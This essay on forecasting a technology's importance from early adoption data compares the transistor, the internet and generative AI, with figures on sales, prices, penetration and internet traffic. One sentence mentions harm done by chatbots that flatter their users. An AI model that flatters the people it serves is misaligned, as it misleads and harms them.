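# Forecasting the Societal Importance of a Technology from Early Adoption Data: The Transistor, the Internet and Generative AI Compared

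## What is being forecast?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate in advance what a technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what difference it will make. Companies, investors and governments need these estimates early, so they rely on whatever evidence comes first. That is usually evidence of use, such as units sold, subscriptions or the share of people who say in surveys that they have tried the technology. Measurable effects on the economy or daily life come later, sometimes by decades. Forecasters now use early evidence of this kind for generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound in response to a request. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists and journalists have compared generative AI's early uptake with that of the personal computer and the internet, and have drawn conclusions about how much it will matter.

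Those conclusions conflate three forecasts: that a technology will work, that it will spread, and that it will change society. Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right.

### Working, spreading and changing society

Engineers judge whether a device will work, and they sometimes get it wrong. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it estimated that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed little more than one. Within a year the British had a turbine running at 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The economist Nathan Rosenberg tells this story in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), but he thinks the question "Will it work?" has had too much attention. He argues that once a working version exists, new uncertainties arise about its uses, its cost and the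 other inventions it will need.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, succeeded as engineering but failed commercially, and it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. The laser worked and spread, but the people closest to it misjudged where it would matter. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent it on the grounds that light waves had never been important to communications. Their mistake was partly understandable, because the optical fibre that would carry laser light over long distances existed only in a primitive form. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000.

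A technology can also spread everywhere and change very little. In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) gives the example of the paper-clip. Nearly every office has them, but nobody thinks they transformed office work.

A forecast about AI can be right about the technology and wrong about its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what the world would look like in 2026. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but his predictions about its social effects largely wrong in direction, which they say he has conceded. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods, the making of products from them, the decision to adopt those products, and the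 slower diffusion of their use through society. They hold that each stage runs at its own speed, so they expect large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Others who study AI dispute that timetable, but the separation of stages does not depend on it.

### Adoption, penetration and intensity

Adoption is the first use or purchase of a technology by a person or firm. Penetration is the share of possible users who have adopted it by a given date, and it depends heavily on who counts as a possible user. In February 2024, 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they had used ChatGPT at some point, according to figures collected in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In the same month, a US Census Bureau survey found that 5.4 per cent of firms had adopted generative AI. Both are penetration rates, and quoting only one can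 make the technology look commonplace or marginal.

Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology once they have it. In *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of how economists measure the spread of technologies, Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out that traditional counts ignore intensity, because they record a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the new machine or all of them do. They give the example of credit card payments per person, which equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments per holder. A country can raise the total by increasing either one. They also cite research on cotton mills around 1910, which found that how intensively mills used their spindles and looms explained most of the productivity gap between countries that all had the machines.

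For generative AI the two measures differ widely. The *Management Science* version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2024, while the technology assisted between 1 and 7 per cent of all hours worked.

A diffusion curve plots penetration or sales against time, and it is often S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, then slows again as fewer people are left to adopt. The inflection point is when growth begins to slow, and the ceiling is the level at which the curve flattens. Economists have several explanations for the slow start. One is that news of a technology travels mainly through people who already use it, and there are few of them at first. Another is that adoption is more expensive or less profitable for some firms than for others, so they wait. In a technology's first years, the data cover only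 the bottom of the S, and forecasters have to guess the rest.

### Three meanings of importance

Edgerton opens his first chapter by asking whether the condom has been more significant in history than the aeroplane. He thinks the importance of a technology is difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess, partly because people mean different things by "importance".

Economic historians usually define a technology's importance as its gain over the next best alternative. The paper-clip matters little by this standard because pins, staples and folders would do nearly as well. In the best-known application, Robert Fogel compared American railways with the canals and horse-drawn wagons that would have carried the goods instead. He estimated that railways had raised US output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent. Since the economy was growing fast, Edgerton notes, the country would have reached the same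 output a year or two later without railways.

Many historians dislike calculations about a past that never happened. Edgerton grants that they are unsatisfactory but replies that nobody can avoid them. A journalist who writes that the world would barely function without computers has made such a calculation, assuming that people would put nothing in the computer's place. Forecasters face a harder problem, because the alternatives to a new technology also improve. Rosenberg observes that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after the iron steamship had arrived, and that new machinery cut their crews by two-thirds. To forecast a technology's gain, one must therefore also forecast how far its rivals will improve.

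Importance can also mean breadth: how many industries use a technology and how many further inventions it prompts. Rosenberg comes close to defining a major innovation this way. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it purely as a pump. Later versions drove textile factories, iron mills, railways and ships, and for a time generated electricity. Economists call this a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. A technology can rank differently on breadth than on economic gain. Fogel's method values the savings from moving goods more cheaply, and it is not well suited to counting any other inventions the railway encouraged.

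The widest meaning is social change, including harm. Edgerton judges that rockets and atomic power, which enthusiasts of the 1950s and 1960s expected to transform the world, are as likely to have made it poorer as richer after all costs and benefits are counted. Social effects are also the hardest to predict, because they depend on how people respond as well as on the device. Narayanan and Kapoor give cars and social media as past examples. Their recent examples are AI companions and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, which surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote in 2025. Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies on ten levels by their effect on society, is an attempt to quantify importance in this sense.

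All three meanings need a date, because a forecast that a technology "will be important" could mean in five years or in fifty. Edgerton finds that technologies generally reach their greatest use decades after their invention. Steam power, for example, mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, both in absolute terms and relative to other sources of power.

### When does "early" begin?

Comparing how fast technologies spread requires choosing a start date for each. This could be the year of invention, the year of the first sale or the year of the first mass-market product. Bick and colleagues chose the mass-market date. They start the personal computer in August 1981, with the IBM PC, and generative AI in November 2022, with ChatGPT. They start the internet in April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. They say they chose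 these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

The choice does a great deal of work. Three popular computers, the Apple II among them, were on sale by 1977, and Bick and colleagues acknowledge that starting there would make the computer look slower. Edgerton notes that conventional timelines put the internet at 1965. The same survey results then give very different speeds:

| Level reached in the United States | Starting date | Years taken |
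|---|---|---|
| 25% of workers using a computer at work (1984) | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 |
| | Apple II and rivals, 1977 | 7 |
| | ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, about 1946 | about 38 |
| 20% of people using the internet (1997) | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 2 |
| | Conventional timeline, 1965 | 32 |

The 1984 survey asked workers whether they directly used "a computer" of any kind, so a clerk at a terminal connected to a large central machine could truthfully answer yes. Offices had such machines well before the IBM PC, and counting from 1981 therefore makes the personal computer's spread look faster than it was. Correcting for this would only widen generative AI's lead, but it means the number of years between a launch and a survey is less certain than it looks on a chart.

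Whether a historical parallel holds can also depend on the start date chosen. In 1996, Rosenberg tried to explain why computers had not yet done much for American productivity. He argued that electricity had taken about forty years from the first dynamos of the early 1880s to have a large effect, and that the computer, which he dated from the microprocessor in 1970, was only about twenty-five years old. Had he counted from ENIAC, the computer would have been about fifty years old, and the parallel would not have explained the delay.

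The measured speed of adoption depends on the end point as much as the starting point. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), published by the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses several comparisons to support its claim that AI has spread at unprecedented speed. Electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. The personal computer took 20 years from its mass-market launch to reach most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Each comparison may be fair on its own terms, but only the one with the internet measures both technologies to the same level of adoption.

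Another drawback of mass-market dates for a forecaster is that people generally learn which product opened the mass market only after it has done so. Part of the case for the IBM PC is that it was the first computer to sell more than a million units, which nobody could have known when it launched in August 1981.

### A component, a network and a service

The transistor, the internet and generative AI are different kinds of thing, and this affects what anyone can count in their early years.

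Physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor, a tiny electronic switch and amplifier, in 1947. Because it is a component, people get transistors inside the radios, telephones and computers they buy without choosing them. Strictly speaking, the adopters are manufacturers. A household survey would have found almost nothing, so the early evidence consists of shipments, prices and the products that engineers designed around the device.

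A new internet user gains little unless there are other people or services to reach. Each user makes the internet more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. Internet adoption statistics count connections and people. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, bases its estimates on subscriber records from regulators and service providers, while the US government's survey asked people whether they used the internet at any location.

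Generative AI reaches most people as a service over existing networks. Anyone with a phone or a laptop can open an account in minutes, often for free, whereas early computer users had to buy expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. In the Harvard Gazette article *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, David Deming, who co-wrote the survey, said that computers and the internet were "base layers" for generative AI and that this was one likely reason for its speed. Its fast start is therefore partly a result of the two earlier technologies it is compared with.

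The early data for generative AI are counts of accounts and weekly users, along with survey answers, and they may grow less complete as the technology matures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns in *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* that people may not report AI built into other tools, such as spell checking or autocomplete. As software makers build more AI into their tools, generative AI will become more like a component, and user surveys will reveal less about it.

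### Does fast uptake predict a large effect?

Most of these comparisons assume that how quickly the public adopts a technology predicts its economic impact, a view the Harvard Gazette describes as widely held. Press coverage of ChatGPT relied on this assumption in early 2023. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* describes headlines announcing that the service had reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. The assumption is reasonable, because people usually adopt a new tool only if it helps them. Rapid adoption therefore suggests that a tool is useful, and a tool that is useful to millions of people should affect the economy.

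Adoption is an imperfect measure of importance because it also depends on cost. People will take up a free service for a small benefit but hesitate over an expensive machine that offers a large one. Bick and colleagues caution that similar rates of use at work for computers and generative AI do not imply equal benefits. On the other hand, they add, low cost may help generative AI spread faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks adoption across several surveys and countries, calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a broader economic impact, though it still treats rising use as a sign of growing importance.

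Forecasters disagree less about the adoption figures than about what they indicate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes one camp that takes the record speed of uptake as a sign that AI faces lower barriers than earlier technologies did, and another that thinks the right measure is how deeply firms have built AI into their work, not how many people have signed up. Small economic effects so far would fit a technology that is integrating slowly, but they would equally fit the early years of a transformative one, since electricity also took decades to raise productivity.

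## What did early data on the transistor show?

For most of its first dozen years, the transistor looked like a minor product in the published figures on factory output, sales and government orders. Engineers writing at the time expected far more of it than those figures implied. They were usually right about the general direction but often wrong about dates, materials and rival devices.

### From page 46 to the hearing aid

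Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in New York on 30 June 1948, six months after its physicists first made one work. The *New York Times* reported it the next day on page 46, at the end of a column of radio news. *Sic Transit Transistor*, a historical essay in *Invention & Technology*, recounts that the magazine *Radio-Craft* called the implications "staggering" because of the device's physics. A vacuum tube, the glass amplifier inside every radio of the day, works only while its filament is hot. The transistor amplified without a filament, so it needed far less power and had nothing to burn out. *Time*'s Science column guessed that its first practical job would be amplifying telephone circuits.

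Only about a fifth of the first transistors worked. *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (Radio-Electronics, 1952) reported that by the spring of 1952 American factories were making nearly 8,500 a month, of which the armed forces took 6,000. A manufacturer who needed a couple of thousand, the magazine noted, would have to buy the country's entire unallocated output for a month. Mail-order catalogues listed transistors at $18 each, far more than a tube. Sales in 1952 therefore partly reflected how many transistors factories could supply, and gave little idea of demand at a lower price.

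The early data also mostly covered a type of transistor that was about to disappear. Nearly all transistors made in 1952 were point-contact types, in which two fine wires touched a germanium crystal. Fewer than 100 a month were junction transistors, which relied on the crystal's internal properties and became the basis for later transistors.

Hearing aids were the first consumer product to switch from tubes to transistors. The Computer History Museum's *1952* page describes the first model, a $229.50 Sonotone with two tubes and one transistor. By 1954, 97 per cent of hearing aids used only transistors. A transistor still cost about five times as much as a comparable tube, but wearers saved the difference on batteries in about a year. Annual sales of hearing aids rose from 225,000 to 335,000.

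Transistors had thus taken over almost all of the small hearing aid market but had a negligible share of electronics as a whole. If each of those 335,000 hearing aids held three transistors, as the first all-transistor model did, they used about a million a year, while the whole industry sold only 1.3 million in 1954. A forecaster who thought hearing aids were the transistor's natural market would have concluded that the market was nearly saturated.

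Portable radios came next. The Regency, the first transistor radio on sale in the United States, reached shops in October 1954 at $49.95 and sold more than 100,000 units. Frank Dukat, who managed transistor products at the electronics company Raytheon, reported the trade association's sales figures in *The Transistor in Industry* (1956). Factories sold 1,317,327 transistors in 1954, worth $5.1 million, and 3,646,802 in 1955, worth $12.3 million. The average price fell from $3.89 to $3.36. Dukat compared these sales with the tubes that went into new entertainment equipment alone, about 250 million a year. Transistor sales in 1955 were about 1.5 per cent of that number.

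The same two figures show sales nearly tripling in a year, but they cannot show where growth would stop. Dukat thought sales could double in 1956. In March of that year, a report in Time's *Business* (1956) already put output at an annual rate of nine million, about two and a half times the previous year's sales.

### Bell's licences as a signal

A second kind of early evidence was the number of companies that wanted to make transistors. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reports that Bell Labs held a symposium on the technology in September 1951 for 139 people from industry, 121 from the armed forces and 41 university scientists, and another in 1952 on production methods for companies that had paid a $25,000 licensing fee. It adds that much of the second symposium's advice soon went out of date because it concerned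 point-contact transistors. According to O'Reilly's *Micro and Macro*, four companies were marketing transistors in 1951, 15 in 1953 and 26 by 1956.

A company that pays for a licence and builds a factory is in effect making a forecast. AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Labs, seemed to make one too when it licensed the transistor to other firms. One of its vice-presidents later explained that if the transistor was as big as they thought, "we couldn't keep it to ourselves". Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, interpret this policy as a bet that other firms' improvements would benefit telephony by more than AT&T lost in revenue.

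But AT&T had other motives for licensing the transistor. The US Department of Justice had filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and Mowery argues that this made the company reluctant to enter a new business or charge high prices for patents. A firm under that pressure might have licensed a much less promising invention. The number of licensees is also a poor guide to how many would succeed. By 1958, 81 companies had entered the field and 50 had given up or were slipping fast, according to Time's *Business* column.

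### The military market and falling prices

Official figures combine transistors with simpler semiconductor components such as diodes. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in the semiconductor industry, reproduces the series. The column for other buyers is the total minus government purchases.

| Year | US semiconductor shipments to federal government ($ million) | To all other buyers ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Government share |
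|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 38% |
| 1956 | 32 | 58 | 90 | 36% |
| 1957 | 54 | 97 | 151 | 36% |
| 1958 | 81 | 129 | 210 | 39% |
| 1959 | 180 | 216 | 396 | 45% |
| 1960 | 258 | 284 | 542 | 48% |

The armed forces had reasons to pay more for transistors than consumers would. A 1952 study found that problems with vacuum tubes kept 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors for a jet fighter's radar and navigation cost ten times as much as tubes, but they needed no cooling, which saved about $50,000 in engine power and airframe.

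Semiconductors therefore looked like mainly a consumer product by units sold, but mainly a defence and industrial one by revenue. *Time* reported in 1958 that industrial and military customers bought a third of the units but accounted for two-thirds of the spending, which implies that they paid about four times as much per unit as everyone else. Langlois and Steinmueller cite the same ratio between military and civilian transistor prices for 1955 to 1959.

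Military demand also depended on events that sales records could not show. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and in 1958 the US Air Force decided to rely on semiconductors for its Minuteman missile. Government purchases more than doubled in 1959 and accounted for over half of that year's growth in shipments.

Large orders then made transistors cheaper, which brought in customers who did not appear in the earlier figures. Mowery cites research by John Tilton, who found that production costs for early semiconductors fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. At those rates, ten doublings would reduce costs to between 3 and 11 per cent of their starting level.

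Sales of silicon transistors fit this pattern. The armed forces wanted them because they tolerated heat better than germanium ones. Langlois and Steinmueller give annual sales and average prices for both types. The totals in the last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Year | Germanium: units (million) and price | Silicon: units (million) and price | All transistors (million) | Total value ($ million) |
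|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27.7 at $1.85 | 1.0 at $17.81 | 28.7 | 69 |
| 1960 | 119.1 at $1.70 | 8.8 at $11.27 | 127.9 | 302 |
| 1963 | 249.4 at $0.69 | 50.6 at $2.65 | 300.0 | 306 |
| 1965 | 333.6 at $0.50 | 274.5 at $0.86 | 608.1 | 403 |

Cumulative sales of silicon transistors, counted from 1957, rose from one million that year to about 500 million by 1965, or nearly nine doublings. The price fell by 95 per cent, from nearly $18 to 86 cents, or about 29 per cent per doubling. This rate is approximate because it uses prices instead of costs and leaves out the few silicon transistors sold before 1957. The market at the 1957 price gave little indication of the market at the 1965 price.

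Consumer demand, as well as military orders, led to large production volumes. Japan made 86 million transistors in 1959, mostly for the growing transistor radio market, and overtook the United States as the largest producer, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. American manufacturers sold about 82 million that year. A forecaster who relied only on American data would have missed about half of the two countries' combined volume.

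### Forecasts made from sales figures

The clearest numerical forecast appears in the same *Time* column that counted the failed companies. Surviving copies are undated, but the column describes one company's 1957 sales as past and the discovery of the transistor as ten years earlier, which places it in 1958. It estimates semiconductor sales for "this year" at $195 million. The actual figure for 1958 was $210 million.

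In 1958, electronics experts told Time that sales would reach $350 million in 1960 and more than $1 billion in 1967. Sales in 1960 were $542 million, so the two-year forecast was more than a third too low. The nine-year forecast was correct, as shipments in 1967 were $1,107 million.

The forecast was correct largely because two errors cancelled. The experts' numbers imply growth of at least 16 per cent a year between 1960 and 1967, whereas actual growth was about 11 per cent a year from a much higher starting point. Some of the money also went to a product the experts could not have had in mind. Integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of semiconductor, accounted for $228 million of shipments in 1967, and nobody had built a complete one by the start of 1958. If the official total includes them, as its heading suggests, other semiconductors came to about $880 million. Without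 integrated circuits, some of their buyers would have bought separate transistors instead, so the forecast might still have come close.

The forecast in *Time*'s 1956 report that production would reach 30 million transistors a year "in a few years" was too cautious. Manufacturers sold 28.7 million in 1957 and 47.1 million in 1958.

Dollar figures could understate the transistor's growth. Revenue from transistors barely moved between 1960 and 1963, from about $302 million to $306 million, and an analyst might have thought the market had reached its ceiling. The number of transistors sold more than doubled over those years, but prices fell almost as fast as volume grew. By 1963 annual sales had also passed Dukat's yardstick of 250 million tubes, even though television makers had hardly begun to use transistors. Television sets accounted for $0.3 million of the $252 million that American buyers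 spent on transistors that year. Transistors outgrew the tube market, which had looked like a natural ceiling in 1956, mainly through their use in missiles, aircraft, computers and portable radios.

### Forecasts made from engineering knowledge

Engineers and technical journalists reached bolder conclusions from what they knew of the device. Before there was any consumer market, Scientific American's *Transistor Boom Begins after Engineers Abandon Cat Whiskers* (August 1951) called it "certain" that transistors would replace tubes in almost every application. The prediction proved right but had no date, and in 1963 manufacturers were still putting tubes in televisions and plug-in radios. In the editorial *Transistor Transition*, Gernsback (February 1953) imagined pocket radios held to the ear and picture tubes that rolled up. Pocket radios were in shops within two years, but rollable screens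 took more than half a century.

People who knew the transistor well could also be pessimistic about it. When it was five years old, Donald Fink, director of research at the electronics company Philco, told Time's *Science* column that most experts, himself included, had been wrong to expect it to do anything a tube could do. He said that moisture ruined transistors and that their tiny wires came loose for no apparent reason. These faults were real, but hermetic sealing soon fixed most of them. In 1956, Dukat declared the early reliability problems over.

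Engineering knowledge was most useful in forecasting the transistor's use in computers. American companies sold only about 150 computer systems in 1955, so sales data gave no reason to expect a large market in computers. But engineers knew that a machine with 25,000 tubes spent much of its time under repair. In 1956 IBM predicted that all electronic computers would use transistors, and in 1958 its head, Thomas Watson Jr., ordered that no new IBM designs use tubes. By 1963 computer makers were buying $41.6 million of transistors a year, slightly more than the makers of all consumer goods combined.

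Sperry Rand, which made the UNIVAC computers, knew much the same things but backed a different device. In 1956 it announced improved magnetic amplifiers, which control current with small coils wound on iron or ferrite cores, and said that tubes and transistors "will be outmoded by devices of this kind". According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, Sperry Rand sold computers built on magnetic amplifiers in 1960 and 1961 and introduced a transistorised UNIVAC only in December 1961. It also had to redesign LARC, a large computer for a government laboratory, around transistors. LARC cost $19 million, against an estimate of $2.85 million. A press release for its own product is weak evidence of what Sperry Rand's engineers believed, but the company acted on the claim for years.

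Dukat's doubts about silicon were more careful. He thought silicon transistors were unlikely to be used in large numbers in radios and televisions, because germanium outperformed silicon in everything except heat resistance and silicon was expensive to purify. He expected silicon to always cost more "unless someone finds a way to purify silicon cheaply". Bell Labs had reached a similar view two years earlier. One of its chemists made a silicon transistor in January 1954, but the laboratory thought it unattractive for commercial production, according to the Computer History Museum's *1954* page. Texas Instruments began selling a silicon transistor that May.

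Sales figures were consistent with Dukat's forecast for years. Silicon made up 3.5 per cent of transistors sold in 1957, and it was still more expensive than germanium in 1965. The planar process, which Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor invented in 1958, overturned the forecast. It builds many flat transistors at once in layers on a slice of silicon, and germanium's physical properties made germanium unsuitable for it. Production of silicon devices overtook that of germanium devices in 1966, and silicon later entered consumer goods in bulk as integrated circuits.

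Sales data predicted the next year or two fairly well but gave no hint of computers. Engineers could see where tubes were failing, and so where transistors would be used, but they were less reliable at predicting which material or rival device would win.

### Why the integrated circuit was missing from the figures

Mervin Kelly, the head of research at Bell Labs, set up the group that invented the transistor partly to find a replacement for vacuum tubes and mechanical relays. Ian Ross, president of Bell Labs in the 1980s, recalled in the Associated Press article *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched* that even the pioneers had talked about "a better replacement" for those two devices. Statisticians later treated transistors similarly, counting them as separate components sold one by one.

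By the late 1950s a large computer might contain 200,000 separate parts, and workers had to connect them all. Many failures occurred in the connections, so better transistors could not prevent them. In the summer of 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, made entirely of semiconductor material. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild showed how the planar process could make the parts and their connections together. Adding components to a chip then raised its cost much less than proportionately.

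Sales data from before 1961 could not include integrated circuits, which were not yet on sale. More importantly, the data were poorly suited to predicting them, because they covered the number and price of separate transistors but not the cost of wiring them together, which integrated circuits reduced. Once integrated circuits were on sale, a chip with hundreds of transistors still counted as one unit, so unit sales would have hidden most of the growth in the number of transistors people were buying.

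In 1952 G.W.A. Dummer, who worked at a British military radar laboratory, gave an early description of the integrated circuit. He wrote that it now seemed possible to build electronic equipment "in a solid block with no connecting wires". It helped that he was thinking about equipment instead of components, but he could not say how to make the block or when anyone would. The US armed forces wanted smaller electronics, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different approach in the 1950s, but the integrated circuit fitted none of their programmes. The Army alone spent $26 million on its version between 1957 and 1963.

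The integrated circuit's first sales figures did not look impressive either. Shipments came to $4 million in 1962, and the government bought all of them. Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using integrated circuits in its System/360 computers. They went into large-scale production because NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. By 1968 shipments had reached $312 million, and the government's share had fallen to 37 per cent.

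## What did early data on the internet show?

Unlike the transistor, the internet had no unit sales to count, so forecasters in the 1990s had to gauge its growth from counts of connected computers, estimates of traffic and household surveys. All showed rapid growth, but at very different rates. Telephone companies and their investors came to rely on a traffic figure that was badly wrong.

### Counting computers, traffic and households

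A host is a computer with its own address on the internet. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, collected worldwide host counts and estimated the traffic on American long-distance networks, or backbones. The host counts below and the traffic figures up to 1996 come from their 1998 paper, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. The later traffic estimates come from their 2001 paper, *Growth of the Internet*. The household figures come from the US government's Current Population Survey.

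| Year | Hosts worldwide (million) | US backbone traffic in December (terabytes a month) | US households online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.3 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 0.6 | 2.0 | |
| 1992 | 1.1 | 4.4 | |
| 1993 | 2.1 | 8.3 | |
| 1994 | 3.9 | 16.3 | |
| 1995 | 9.5 (January 1996) | unknown | |
| 1996 | 16.1 (January 1997) | 1,500 | |
| 1997 | 29.7 (January 1998) | 2,500–4,000 | 18.6% (October) |
| 1998 | | 5,000–8,000 | 26.2% (December) |
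| 1999 | | 10,000–16,000 | |
| 2000 | | 20,000–35,000 | 41.5% (August) |

The number of internet hosts grew steadily between 1990 and 1998, doubling about every 13 months. But host counts did not measure how many people used each machine or what they did with it, so they missed a surge in use. Between late 1994 and the end of 1996, hosts grew about fourfold while traffic grew about ninetyfold. Millions of people had opened home accounts, and new web browsers displayed pictures, which take far more data than text.

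Some of that jump may come from a change in the traffic data. The figures up to 1994 cover a single, well-measured backbone that the National Science Foundation funded. From 1996 they are estimates for all the commercial backbones, whose owners kept their traffic statistics private. But network engineers who had worked through the period later confirmed to Odlyzko that traffic had surged suddenly.

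Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate 1997 internet traffic indirectly. They started from the public exchange points where networks pass data to one another, which carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. They assumed that half of all traffic never left its original provider's network and that 40 per cent of the rest crossed at private exchanges. That left 30 per cent for the public ones, which implied a total of 4,000 terabytes a month. They checked this against the telephone company MCI, which reported about 740 terabytes a month and carried 20 to 30 per cent of all traffic, implying a total of 2,500 to 3,700. Their assumptions were rough, but an error of a factor of two would not have changed their conclusions about growth.

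Traffic is also a poor measure of value. American mobile phone calls at the end of 2000 amounted to about 1,500 terabytes a month, less than a tenth of internet traffic. Yet mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion that year, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion.

Household surveys came closest to measuring adoption, but they started late. The Current Population Survey had asked about computers since 1984 but did not ask about internet use until 1997, after the surge. Before then, forecasters had to rely on private estimates, which for 1995 ranged from 8 million to 30 million users worldwide. Counting households online also missed changes in how much people used the internet. After America Online, a large internet provider, introduced a flat monthly price, its customers tripled their time online to 45 minutes a day within a year and a half.

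### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The Associated Press reported this as a statement by the government. Later in the report, the department attributed the figure to UUNET, a large backbone operator owned by the telephone company WorldCom. The department had taken it from a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which had got it from UUNET. The same page of the report had a table showing that the number of internet hosts grew by 52 per cent in the year to July 1997.

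Three years contain about 10.95 periods of 100 days, so traffic that doubled every 100 days would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 10.95, or about 1,980. Traffic that doubled every year would grow eightfold over the same period, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 250.

Traffic of 3,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 would have grown to 24,000 by the end of 2000 if it had doubled every year, and to about 6 million if it had doubled every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that it was 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000. Six million terabytes would have been about 40 gigabytes a month for each of America's 150 million users. In 1997 a typical home customer, online for 25 hours a month over a telephone line, downloaded about 56 megabytes a month.

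Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996. Coffman and Odlyzko found that it had doubled yearly before then and returned to roughly that rate in 1997. They also found that Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996, so the Commerce Department had mistaken the growth of two unusually fast years for the normal rate.

UUNET also probably wasn't measuring traffic. After the crash, Yochi Dreazen of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that, according to people familiar with the company, it routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom officials conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled that fast, and said the number described the capacity of their own backbone. But even capacity grew more slowly than claimed. In May 2000, UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, showed slides in which the network's capacity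 grew about sevenfold a year, whereas doubling every 100 days would mean more than twelvefold growth.

Coffman and Odlyzko published their correction in October 1998, but executives and officials were still repeating the claim two years later. UUNET's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that usage had doubled every three months for five years. In *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (Odlyzko, 2010), engineers explained why they had not challenged the claim. Many who had joined small providers in the late 1990s believed it because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at large networks knew it was false but did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim helped them win budgets. Managers at the provider Genuity worried that disclosing slower growth would make customers think the company was losing market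 share.

At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. They had not heard of the work their company's researchers had published. When Odlyzko showed them that traffic was only about doubling each year, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's traffic was quadrupling and its market share was therefore rising.

### From a wrong growth rate to unused cable

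For telephone companies deciding how much long-distance cable to build, the growth of total demand mattered more than the growth of the internet alone. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a talk Odlyzko gave in December 2002, gives the internet's share of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 as only a tenth. The last column below is calculated from the growth rates in that talk.

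| Network | Share of US long-distance bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 1.5-fold |
| Private company lines and similar services | 45% | 40% | 3.8-fold |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 16-fold |
| All three together | 100% | | about 4-fold |

If the internet had instead doubled every 100 days, its tenth of the network alone would have raised total demand about 2,500-fold by the end of 2001. Over the same four years, companies increased potential fibre capacity about 500-fold, which would have been too little, so a company that believed the claim had good reason to build. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* recounts that in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited the doubling to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

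Most of the 500-fold increase in capacity came from better equipment. Companies laid about five times as many miles of fibre, close to the fourfold growth in demand. But new equipment that sent many colours of light down one strand also multiplied each strand's capacity by about 100. Forecasters who predicted demand correctly could still have misjudged the glut if they had ignored this improvement.

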